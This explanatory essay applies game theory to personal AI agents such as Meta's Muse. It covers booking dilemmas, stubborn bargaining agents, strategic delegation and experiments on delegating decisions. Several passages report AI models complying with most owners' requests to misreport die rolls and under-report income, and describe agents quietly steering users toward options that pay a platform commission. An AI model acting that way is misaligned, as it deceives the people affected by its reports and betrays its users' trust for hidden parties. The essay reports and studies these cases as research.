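# Equilibria and outcomes when many people deploy personal AI agents

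## Personal agents, their owners and the games between them

A personal agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of one person in ways that affect other people. It may buy a washing machine, book a dental appointment, negotiate rent or send out job applications. The person it acts for is its owner (economists say "principal"). A chatbot that only drafts an email for someone to send is not a personal agent in this sense, but the same model becomes one if it can send the email itself.

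When many people have agents, what each owner gets depends partly on what the other owners' agents do. Two agents may try to book the last table at a restaurant, bargain with each other over a price, or slow down a website that both query. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, and a few of its concepts are enough to state the problem exactly.

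### What personal agents do in late 2026

The economic case for agents is that they can lower transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, negotiating a deal and enforcing it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that these costs are largely human time, which an agent replaces with cheap computation. Someone with a broken sink might ring two or three plumbers, whereas an agent can compare many quotes at once, book a plumber and check that the work gets done. The economists also expect agents to take on jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, such as opening talks in January 2026 over a holiday let for the summer of 2027. So agents should make transactions cheaper and lead to many more attempted transactions, and much of the trouble comes from the increase in attempts.

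Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Muse can send email, book travel and fill out forms for its users and, in Meta's words, "negotiate on their behalf" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). OpenAI followed some weeks later with its own agent, Dots. Both products can access their owners' emails, logins and calendars (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

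On 21 October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). This is the company's own count, and an account is not the same as a regular user. Zuckerberg said around 25% of users used Muse daily and that shopping was the most common use (Asianet Newsable, *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*). If that share applies to all the accounts, about 2.5 million people use Muse on a given day. The analytics firm Sensor Tower counted 10.9 million downloads (The Daily Upside, *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*), an outside estimate that is consistent with Meta's total. In October OpenAI still restricted Dots to its high-paying customers.

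US consumers say they are more willing to let an agent complete tasks than to let it buy things on its own. The consultancy Accenture surveyed 4,048 of them in August and early September and found that 58% would let an agent complete tasks for them, 22% would let it decide what to buy, and 8% would let it make purchases independently, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Nearly 3 in 10 shoppers trust AI more than themselves*. The respondents were describing what they would be willing to do, and most had never owned such an agent. Actual behaviour lagged behind stated willingness, at least before Muse. The marketing agency VML surveyed 28,000 consumers in 17 countries in May and June and found that AI engines accounted for only 2.7% of the purchase stage of shopping, according to Marketing Brew's *Global consumers are using AI, but it hasn’t yet translated to shopping* (2026).

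For now, agents with different owners probably affect one another mainly through the shops, inboxes and booking systems they all use. But direct contact has begun. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, reproduces a post by a man who had his agent ask his sister's agent for her Netflix code. Meta intends much more direct contact between agents. Zuckerberg said he wants to establish a "Muse network" that becomes more valuable as more people and businesses join it (Global News, *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*, 2026).

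### Two stages

Each owner first picks an agent, decides what it is allowed to do, and gives it a goal. The agents then interact, directly or through some shared resource, and act without further instruction. The first stage is itself a game, called here the agent-choice game, because the best agent for one owner may depend on which agents the others have picked.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) sketch a formal model in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain over the gains from a deal. People also have a practical reason to leave individual decisions to their agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that agents make many decisions too quickly and too often for anyone to approve each one. The owner instead controls the policy, a general instruction such as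 "get me the earliest slot you can".

A bad result can come from how the agents act or from what their owners tell them to do. If an agent carries out sensible instructions badly, the obvious fix is a better model. But even when every agent does exactly what its owner asked, the owners' instructions may conflict. Better models do not resolve that conflict, and they could pursue the conflicting instructions more effectively.

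### A service that two agents share

Willis and colleagues give the example of many assistants, each working for a different user, all using one online service that limits how many requests it will handle. Each assistant can use the service heavily or hold back, and if too many use it heavily, it slows down for everyone.

In a simple case with two owners, Ana and Ben each have an agent that uses the same booking service. An agent can hold back, sending only the requests it needs, or grab, sending as many as possible to be first in the queue. The numbers below give the monthly value of the service to each owner, in a unit both would accept, such as tens of dollars.

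| | Ben's agent holds back | Ben's agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent holds back** | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 1, Ben 4 |
| **Ana's agent grabs** | Ana 4, Ben 1 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

If Ben's agent holds back, Ana gets 3 when her agent also holds back and 4 when it grabs. If Ben's agent grabs, she gets 1 when her agent holds back and 2 when it grabs. Grabbing is the best reply in both cases, so Ana's agent does not need to predict what Ben's agent will do. The table is symmetric, so the same reasoning holds for Ben. Both agents grab, and each owner gets 2.

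That result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one can gain by changing only their own. If Ana alone switched to holding back, she would fall from 2 to 1. The table has no other equilibrium. If both agents hold back, either owner can go from 3 to 4 by switching to grabbing. If only one agent grabs, the other agent's owner can go from 1 to 2 by switching to grabbing too.

Yet both owners would prefer the top left cell, where each gets 3 instead of 2. Moving there is a Pareto improvement, which means it makes at least one person better off (here, both) and no one worse off. A social dilemma is a situation in which each player does better by defecting, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. This two-player version is called the prisoner's dilemma.

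A short formula shows where the loss comes from. Ana's payoff is

3 + (1 if her own agent grabs) − (2 if Ben's agent grabs).

Grabbing therefore adds 1 to the payoff of the owner whose agent does it and reduces the other owner's payoff by 2, whatever else happens. The loss of 2 is an externality, a loss that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Defection here means any action that benefits one owner but causes a larger loss to the others. With more than two owners, the loss from each grab spreads over many people and becomes harder to trace.

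Total welfare, the sum of what everyone gets, is 6 when both hold back, 5 when one grabs and 4 when both grab. Willis and colleagues use such a total to score their simulations, rescaled so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. On that scale the three totals become 1, 0.5 and 0.

The total is a convenient but crude measure because it treats a dollar to Ana as equal to a dollar to Ben. Moving from mutual grabbing (2 each) to one-sided grabbing (4 and 1) raises the total, but it is not a Pareto improvement because one owner is worse off.

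### Coordinated, adequate and stuck

The table shows two of the three kinds of result that matter for a population of agents. A coordinated outcome captures nearly all the gains available to the people affected. In the table, this is both agents holding back, which gives them 3 each, while taking turns at grabbing would average 2.5. A defection equilibrium is a stable state in which most agents defect and all owners would prefer mutual restraint, shown in the cell with 2 each.

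An adequate outcome is better for people than having no agents but leaves known gains unrealised. Identifying one requires a figure for life without agents, which the table lacks. Suppose that Ana and Ben would each get 2.2 from the service if both booked by hand, and that each agent grabs on some share *p* of occasions, perhaps because the service blocks the rest. Each owner then averages 3 + *p* − 2*p*, which is 3 − *p*. At *p* = 0.5 they get 2.5 each, which is adequate because it is less than the 3 they could have had but more than they would get by hand. Above *p* = 0.8, both would be better off if personal agents did not exist.

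An owner who regrets the whole arrangement can still be right to keep the agent if others keep theirs. If Ana goes back to booking by hand while Ben's agent keeps grabbing, she does not recover her 2.2, which depended on Ben also booking by hand. She probably gets close to the 1 that a restrained agent would have got her.

The baseline also affects how worrying a defection equilibrium is. If booking by hand had been worth only 1.5, mutual grabbing at 2 each would leave both owners better off than before. It would be a defection equilibrium but also, technically, an adequate one. The labels can overlap because "defection" compares the outcome with what the owners could achieve together, while "adequate" compares it with a world without agents. Testing for adequacy outside a toy example is harder and needs evidence from markets.

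### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Social dilemmas are only one kind of bad result among agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by what the agents want and whether outsiders would want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share an objective. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it in simulated driving with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one copy on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, though neither had anything to gain from blocking an ambulance. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40. In Ana and Ben's case, miscoordination would occur if both agents tried to avoid the busy hour by moving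 their requests to the same quiet one.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose objectives partly overlap and partly diverge. In such an outcome, at least one agent could have done better without another doing worse. Their everyday example is an assistant that books every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. In the payoff table, only mutual grabbing counts as conflict. One-sided grabbing leaves one owner with 1, but no other cell would give that owner more without giving the other less.

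Collusion is cooperation that other people have reason not to want, and the standard case is collusion among sellers. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and investigations summarised by Hammond and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The table for Ana and Ben can also describe this case if each owns a petrol station and "hold back" means not undercutting the other's price. They still prefer 3 each to 2 each, but now drivers pay for the difference. Whether mutual restraint counts as a coordinated outcome therefore depends on how it affects people the table leaves out, which is why the definition refers to the people affected and not just to the owners.

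Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another. For conflict and collusion, however, they allow that more capable agents may produce worse outcomes, because these problems come from what the agents are trying to achieve.

### Why a loyal agent does not remove the problem

Much work on AI safety concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its owner, the result can still be bad for the owners. The agents in the table are already perfectly aligned. Ana's agent makes no mistakes, has no aims of its own and cannot be tricked, and it grabs because grabbing is better for Ana.

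Suppose Ana's agent also gives Ben's payoff a weight *w*, where 0 means ignoring Ben and 1 means counting him equally with Ana. Grabbing raises Ana's payoff by 1 and lowers Ben's by 2, so the agent will hold back whenever 2*w* > 1, which means *w* > 1/2. If both agents gave the other owner a weight above 1/2, each owner would get 3, rather than the 2 they get from perfectly loyal agents.

Ana has no reason to pick the considerate agent if Ben doesn't do the same. If Ben's agent is loyal to him alone, her considerate agent will hold back while his grabs, and she gets 1 instead of the 2 she would get with a loyal agent. If Ben's agent is considerate, she gets 4 with a loyal agent and only 3 with a considerate one. When agents simply carry out their instructions, the agent-choice game has the same payoffs as the game between the agents, so the owners face the same dilemma.

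Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own actor is not enough to prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. Shahidi and colleagues make a similar argument from economics, that adopting an agent can be rational for each person while the resulting equilibrium is worse than it could be. In their example, a job applicant benefits from an agent that writes a tailored cover letter at almost no cost, but when every applicant uses one, employers receive too many letters and find it harder to pick the right person.

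The dilemma may vanish if Ana cares about Ben, because a loyal agent serves whatever she cares about. If Ben is her brother, she may well tell her agent to consider his interests too, and the payoffs should then include that concern. The dilemma is most serious among strangers, as most users of a booking service are. The example also assumes that the agents meet only once, cannot make binding promises and cannot tell who they are dealing with. Relaxing those assumptions can change the equilibrium, and most of the serious reasons for optimism depend on doing so.

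Real agents may not be perfectly loyal. Shahidi and colleagues warn that an agent supplied by a platform may steer its user towards the platform's interests, and Asianet Newsable reported that Meta plans to collect fees from businesses on transactions that Muse facilitates. This kind of disloyalty doesn't help Ben, because the agent favours the merchant or the platform, and the dilemma goes away only if Ana's agent gives weight to the other people in the queue.

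## Choosing an agent as a move in a game

In the booking example, choosing an agent was the same as choosing an action, because an agent told to grab would grab and the other agent did not react. In bargaining, each side responds to what it knows about the other, so owners can gain by sending an agent whose aims differ from their own. Economists call this strategic delegation, and they worked out the main results decades ago for human agents such as union negotiators and company managers.

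### An agent that cannot give way

The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes two ways an agent can strengthen its owner's position. The owner can give the agent instructions that are hard or impossible to change and let the other side see them, or choose an agent with incentives of its own. In Schelling's example, an insurance company's threat to sue after a car accident is more credible than a private driver's because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases.

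Schelling (1980) adds a numerical example in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Column first chooses left or right, and Row then chooses top or bottom. If Column chooses left, Row's best choice is top, which gives Row 5 and Column 3. If Column chooses right, Row's best choice is bottom, which gives Row 1 and Column 5. Column therefore chooses right, and Row gets 1.

Suppose Row irreversibly hands the second move to a third party who prefers top no matter what Column does. Column would get only 2 by going right, so Column goes left and Row gets 5. Even if Row paid the third party 2, Row would keep 3 instead of 1.

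The agent is useful to Row because it would play top if Column went right, even though that would leave Row with 0 instead of 1. Column can foresee this and so avoids going right. Schelling concludes that it can be rational to choose an irrational agent.

### When both owners send a stubborn agent

Suppose Ben wants to buy Ana's piano, which is worth $200 to her and $300 to him. A sale creates a gain of $100 for them to divide. Assume that if they haggle in person, they agree on $250 and gain $50 each. Either could demand $80 of the gain and threaten to walk away, but the threat is weak because both would rather take $20 than lose the sale.

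Now each sends an agent. A flexible agent tries to get a good price but accepts any deal that is better than none. A stubborn agent refuses any gain below 80.

| | Ben's agent is flexible | Ben's agent is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent is flexible** | Ana 50, Ben 50 | Ana 20, Ben 80 |
| **Ana's agent is stubborn** | Ana 80, Ben 20 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

Game theorists call this structure chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In Schelling's version, one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other realises this and has to yield.

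Ana's best choice depends on Ben's. If Ben's agent is flexible, she gets 80 with a stubborn agent and 50 with a flexible one. If his agent is stubborn, she gets 0 with a stubborn agent and 20 with a flexible one. The game has two equilibria in which neither owner randomizes. In both, one agent is stubborn and the other gives in, and each owner would prefer to have the stubborn one. If both choose stubborn agents, there is no sale, and each loses the 50 they would have gained by haggling in person. Schelling counted this kind of stalemate among the general risks of commitment.

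Mutual stubbornness in chicken is not an equilibrium, because either owner could gain 20 by backing down. This differs from the booking example, where the bad outcome lasts because neither owner wants to change strategy alone. But a stubborn agent in chicken is only worth sending if its owner can't recall it.

Now suppose, with the same payoffs, that owners in a large population meet at random, that each uses the same agent for buying and selling, and that a share *q* of the agents are stubborn. A flexible agent earns 50 − 30*q* on average and a stubborn one earns 80 − 80*q*. Newcomers do better with a stubborn agent when *q* is below 0.6 and with a flexible one when it is above, so the population tends to settle at 60% stubborn. At that point 36% of sales fail and owners average 32 each, compared with the 50 they would get in person, though the agent does save them time. If owners could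 use different agents for buying and selling, a convention might develop in which, for example, sellers' agents are always stubborn and buyers' agents always give way, so that every sale goes through but on very unequal terms.

### The choice has to be visible and hard to undo

Schelling describes a commitment as a move in which a player reduces some of his own payoffs "visibly and irreversibly". A stubborn agent loses much of its value if its commitment is hidden or reversible.

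To start with visibility, suppose Ben's agent gives in when it can verify that Ana's agent is stubborn, but otherwise assumes she is bluffing and holds out for half. If verification succeeds with probability *v*, Ana's stubborn agent earns 80*v* on average, while a flexible one earns 50. Stubbornness earns more only if *v* is above 0.625. That condition may be hard to meet, because any agent can claim, truthfully or not, that its owner has forbidden it to go lower. Schelling points out that communicating a commitment takes evidence as well as words.

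Ana also has to be unable to change her mind. If her phone asks her to approve a gain of 20 before the offer expires, she will probably say yes, so Ben's agent only needs to wait. In the model in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024), the AI advises and the user has the final say on every action that affects payoffs. Such an agent does not commit its owner to anything. The paper leaves open whether delegating to AI makes commitments more or less credible.

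According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), delegation seems to have worked as a commitment in behavioural experiments, where participants could not change course during the game. Experimenters can enforce that rule, but the owner of a personal agent can often rewrite its instructions in seconds. An approval step that a provider adds for safety would also prevent some stand-offs between stubborn agents, but it would remove any advantage a stubborn agent gave its owner.

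### Managers who chase sales

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) applied the idea to competing companies. Their basic model has two firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner first writes a contract that rewards the firm's manager for a mix of profit and sales revenue. The managers, who know each other's contracts, then decide how much to produce. A manager whose pay depends partly on sales produces more, and the rival's manager responds by producing less.

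To put numbers on this, let the market price be 20 minus total output, and let each unit cost 5 to make. Each owner chooses between a manager who maximises profit and one whose contract puts a weight of 0.4 on profit and 0.6 on sales. (Those are the weights both owners would choose in equilibrium if they could pick any mix.) Fershtman and Judd's formulas then give these profits:

| | Firm 2 rewards profit only | Firm 2 also rewards sales |
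|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 rewards profit only** | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| **Firm 1 also rewards sales** | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

The sales-minded manager behaves as if each unit cost 2 instead of 5. If only one firm has such a manager, its profit rises from 25 to 28, partly because the other firm cuts its output from 5 to 4. But both owners have this incentive, and when both reward sales they earn 18 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the owners, though customers benefit because the price falls from 10 to 8.

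The effect reverses when firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. Each owner then wants a manager who keeps the price high, because the rival's manager will respond by raising prices too. Both owners earn more and customers pay more. So people may choose agents that are more or less aggressive, depending on how the other side responds.

Fershtman and Judd also prove that owners' reason to distort their managers' incentives disappears as the number of firms grows. In the example above, managers would treat the unit cost of 5 as about 3.7 with ten firms and about 4.85 with a hundred. Strategic delegation therefore matters most when a few parties face each other, as in the sale of a piano, while one shopper among millions has little reason to choose an agent for its effect on other people's agents.

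An owner can also make an agent impossible to manipulate by leaving it no discretion. If both owners ordered their managers to produce 5 units, neither could gain by hiring an aggressive manager, since the rival's output would not change. Fershtman and Judd argue that owners would not want such rigid contracts when demand is uncertain, because the manager is there to respond to conditions the owner cannot observe. Most personal agents are used for the same reason.

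Fershtman and Judd assume that contracts are visible and stable, arguing that firms rarely change managers' contracts and that managers would learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings. A private prompt is harder to observe and easier to change than a manager's contract, so their result probably applies better to the choice of a well-known agent product than to the instructions an owner gives it.

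### The agent-choice game in general form

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (2026), give a general definition of the agent-choice game. There are *n* owners. Owner *i* picks an agent *a*ᵢ from a set *A*ᵢ of available agents, which may differ in their underlying model, prompt or tools. The list of everyone's choices is *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). The payoff *u*ᵢ(*a*) is what owner *i* can expect once all the agents have interacted, after subtracting the cost of owner *i*'s own agent. A list of choices *a*\* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every owner *i* and every alternative agent *a*ᵢ′ in *A*ᵢ,

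*u*ᵢ(*a*\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ′, *a*\*₋ᵢ),

where *a*\*₋ᵢ stands for the unchanged choices of all the other owners. The payoffs summarise whatever happens between the agents, so the definition works for haggling, booking or anything else. It also says nothing about how the agents arrive at those payoffs.

In the main example, two owners use agents to negotiate a contract. Player 1 chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. Player 2 has the same choice and can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Each player receives a share of the joint gain, or surplus, minus the cost of their own agent. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff.

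| | Strong, no tool | Strong with tool | Cheap, no tool | Cheap with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 2.82, 4.64 | 3.41, 4.81 | 2.51, 5.04 |
| **Player 1: cheap** | 4.84, 2.24 | 4.05, 2.36 | 4.62, 3.85 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1 does better with the cheap model in every column: 4.84 against 3.91, 4.05 against 2.82, 4.62 against 3.41, and 3.90 against 2.51. Player 2 does best with the cheap model and the tool in both rows, getting 5.04 in the top row (next best 4.81) and 3.90 in the bottom row (next best 3.85). Each player therefore has a strictly dominant choice, one that is best whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where each gets 3.90.

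Both players would be better off if they used strong models and no tool, which would give them 3.91 and 4.23. But that outcome isn't stable, because each could gain by switching alone. Player 1 could switch to the cheap model and get 4.84, leaving Player 2 with 2.24. Player 2 could switch to the cheap model with the tool and get 5.04, leaving Player 1 with 2.51.

These temptations follow from the parameters behind the table. The strong model costs Player 1 about 2.40 more than the cheap one. If Player 2 also has a strong model, Player 1's upgrade adds more to the surplus (about 3.45) than it costs, but Player 2 receives about half of the increase. The price tool costs 0.91 and adds only 0.24 to the surplus, so the players together lose 0.67 when Player 2 adds it to the cheap model. Player 2 still wants it because it shifts about 8 percentage points of the surplus from Player 1 to Player 2.

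Unlike in chicken, players can fall into this trap without seeing each other's agents. A dominant choice is best even for someone who knows nothing about the other side, so hiding the agents would not help.

Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, and some of the margins are very small. Player 1 would gain less than 0.01 by moving from the equilibrium to the profile with two strong models. Player 2 gains only 0.05 from the tool when Player 1 uses the cheap model. If the tool cost 0.1 more, Player 2 would drop it, and the equilibrium payoffs would be 4.62 and 3.85, which have the highest total in the table. The example proves that such a trap can exist, but it doesn't show how common these traps are.

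Their second game has two owners who each pick a language model. Its payoffs are the average bargaining payoffs of 13 models in GLEE, a benchmark of economic games played by language models. In the only equilibrium, the owner whose agent makes the first offer picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a combined payoff of about 0.073. A scheme that recommended other combinations and paid owners to follow the advice would raise this to about 0.095, or 30% more, before counting the payments. This is better evidence that agent choice can be inefficient, because the payoffs come from games that models actually played. But the models are now old, and the data do not show which models real owners would choose.

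### Who really makes the choice

Madmon and Tennenholtz imagine owners who choose their agents' models, prompts, tools and even training methods. Someone who signs up for Muse chooses a product and tells it what to do, but Meta decides most of the rest.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an older distinction in economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. If an AI system selects the options and frames the trade-offs, a manager who signs off on the result may have only formal authority. An owner who picks one of three hotels their agent proposed is in much the same position.

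Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the other parties an agent may serve, such as its developer, a platform or advertisers. They worry that these parties could shape an agent's behaviour in ways its user can't detect. They expect users with technical skills, data and money to protect themselves by customising their agents. People who use a commercial agent without customising it can do little more than change the prompt, and the agent may influence them more than they influence it. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often this happens.

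Economists can model shadow principals using common agency, in which a single agent deals with several principals, each with their own payoffs. The model in *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023), for example, has one agent and at least two principals, who each offer the agent a contract. A hotel chain that pays an agent's provider for bookings could be another principal in the game.

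The owner may then have to play a game with their own agent. Immorlica and colleagues analyse a case in which the user states a preference and the AI picks the option with the highest stated value, minus a penalty that its designer attached to some options. Suppose one hotel is worth 10 to Ana and another, which pays a commission, is worth 8. If the designer attaches a penalty of 3 to hotels that pay no commission, the agent scores the first hotel 7 and the second 8, and books the second. If Ana knows about the penalty, she can claim the first hotel is worth 12, and the agent will score it 9 and book it. But Immorlica and colleagues show that misstating preferences can backfire when the user is unsure which options are available.

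### A few providers and many owners

Little data has been published on who supplies personal agents. Still, Muse has grown quickly, and a few large companies seem likely to supply most agents. If one company sets the defaults for millions of people, it may be more realistic to treat the company as the player.

This could change the outcome, as the booking example shows. Suppose each of many owners gains 1 if their own agent grabs and loses 2 times the share of all agents that grab. One owner's agent has almost no effect on that share, so each owner does better if it grabs. But a provider with a share *s* of the market changes all its agents at once. If they switch from holding back to grabbing, each of its users gains 1 and loses 2*s*. A provider that cares about its users' average payoff will therefore hold back if it has more than half the market.

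Suppose a provider with 60% of the market has its agents hold back, while all its competitors' agents grab. Its users get 2.2 each, more than the 2 they would get if its agents grabbed too. The competitors' users get 3.2. If people notice the difference and can easily switch, they will leave the restrained provider until its share falls below half, and then it will want its agents to grab too. Concentration reduces the problem only if users stay where they are, perhaps because switching is a nuisance or they can't tell which agents do better.

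Concentration could also make strategic delegation more important. A single shopper can't easily prove that their agent is stubborn, but a provider could publish a rule for all its agents, and breaking it would damage the provider's reputation in millions of other negotiations. Schelling observed that bargainers gain an advantage when they can point to many other negotiations that a concession would harm. Two or three large providers with such rules would be much more like Fershtman and Judd's two firms than a crowd of shoppers, and could end up in the same stand-off as Ana and Ben's stubborn agents.

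However, a provider's interests could make a stand-off less likely. Schelling noted that some bargaining agents are paid more for reaching an agreement than for getting good terms. If a provider earned a flat fee for each completed sale, it would want flexible agents on both sides. Ana and Ben would then get 50 each, whereas owners in the population with 60% stubborn agents average 32. A commission based on the price would give the provider a reason to favour Ana, the seller.

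The agent-choice game can include all of this. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest adding outside parties as players when they have a significant stake. The many-player version is wrong if it assumes that owners freely choose everything about their agents. When owners rarely change the defaults or switch products, the main players are the providers and the businesses that pay them. When switching is easy, owners' choices still matter, because a provider whose agents show restraint can lose customers to one whose agents do not.

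## How delegating changes what people choose

Experiments suggest that handing a decision to a machine changes what people want, making them less honest in some settings and more generous to their group in others. The agent-choice game leaves this out because it assumes owners have the same aims whether or not they delegate.

### Reporting dice through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report die rolls. Each participant saw ten rolls on a screen and earned the total they reported, in cents. An honest report paid 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes paid 60. The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate to a simple program in one of three ways.

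| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Entered each roll | about 95% |
| Rule | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports to train the program | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they were offered, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

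Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how uncomfortable people feel about cheating. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie ("if the roll is 2, report 6"), but someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the machine lie without telling it how.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would have picked it 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, so the direction of the effect seems reliable.

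Owners of personal agents mostly give instructions in words. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. They said about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate for explicit rules. Instructions for humans and for machines did not clearly differ.

AI agents complied with requests to cheat more often than human agents did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In a follow-up about tax, where under-reporting income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, the four models complied about 60% of the time. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two experiments, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions. All four models are old, and current ones may behave differently. The most effective remedy was adding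 a sentence to the owner's prompt that explicitly banned misreporting die rolls, but this works only if someone has foreseen that way of cheating.

In a supplementary study, which comes closest to the agent-choice game, participants saw how agents had reported die rolls and picked one to act for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Real customers may choose providers the same way.

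### Meeting a shared target

An earlier experiment suggested the opposite. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a member could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone had a 90% chance of losing what they had left. If everyone paid 2 every round, the group would meet the target exactly and each person would keep 20.

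When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person picked one of five ready-made agents, 13 of 15 groups reached it, and when each person programmed their own agent, 7 of 8 did. Nobody could change their agent during the game. Of the mixed groups of three people and three agents, 11 of 16 reached the target, about the same rate as people alone. Payoffs were more unequal whenever agents took part.

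These samples are small. Across both kinds of delegation, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people playing in person. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

A larger experiment by an overlapping team, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), did not find the same improvement. It involved 460 people in 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. Participants either played the game themselves or programmed an agent to play, and had either three or five possible contributions per round. They then played a second game they had not been told about, and delegators could reprogram their agents before it began.

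People who delegated contributed in more rounds, but their groups were no more successful. With three possible contributions, success rates did not differ significantly. With five, 91% of the groups playing in person reached the target, compared with significantly fewer of the delegating groups in both games. With three possible contributions, delegating groups also overshot the target on average in the first game, contributing 91.78, almost 12 more than they needed. An agent could respond to the running total, but only in ways its owner had planned.

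The difference in risk may explain part of the discrepancy. At 90% risk, members of a group in which nobody pays keep an average of 4 units each, compared with 20 if everyone pays a fair share. At 50% risk, paying nothing also leaves them with an average of 20, so a group has much less reason to aim for the target.

The 90% version isn't a prisoner's dilemma either. If the others pay their fair share, a member who does the same keeps 20, and one who pays nothing can expect 4. Everyone paying a fair share is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is nobody paying, because one person cannot reach the target alone. The players need to trust each other enough to reach the better equilibrium. But in Ana and Ben's booking example, each agent does better by grabbing, whatever the other does. Even a solid finding that agents help groups reach a shared target would not show that they help there.

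### Advisors, coaches and delegates

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied bargaining among 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Advisor suggested a move that the player could edit, a Coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a Delegate made the move without asking. Players could play any turn without help.

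When participants were asked which AI they would use again, 44% chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% chose none. Yet groups seemed to gain most when they had the Delegate. Groups without AI captured about 54% of the available gains from trade. Access to the Delegate added about 8 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the Coach and less than 1 for the Advisor.

The evidence for the Delegate's advantage is weak. The advantage is not statistically significant after correction for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10), and the groups without AI came from an earlier study. Zhu and colleagues attribute the advantage to a "human filter", meaning that players with an Advisor or Coach ignored good suggestions or made them more cautious. But players who asked the Advisor for a proposal submitted it unchanged 71% of the time. The Advisor and Delegate groups also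 made similar numbers of trades that began with AI help (158 and 160), and the average value of these trades to the two traders combined was similar (3.20 and 3.29).

The larger difference was in the trades people proposed unaided, which were worth 3.11 in Delegate games and 2.68 in Advisor games. Perhaps players learned to trade more boldly after seeing the Delegate's offers. The researchers acknowledge that the players who turned the Delegate down may also have been the better bargainers. Because players did not know who was using AI, the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted the same offers if they had known an AI made them.

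The reluctance to delegate is better supported. In the dice and tax experiments, 74% of people who had tried both said they would rather do the task themselves next time, and most participants in the 2022 group experiment said the same. However, these were short games that people had signed up to play, and people may feel differently about a long chore such as phoning plumbers all afternoon.

### What could reconcile the results

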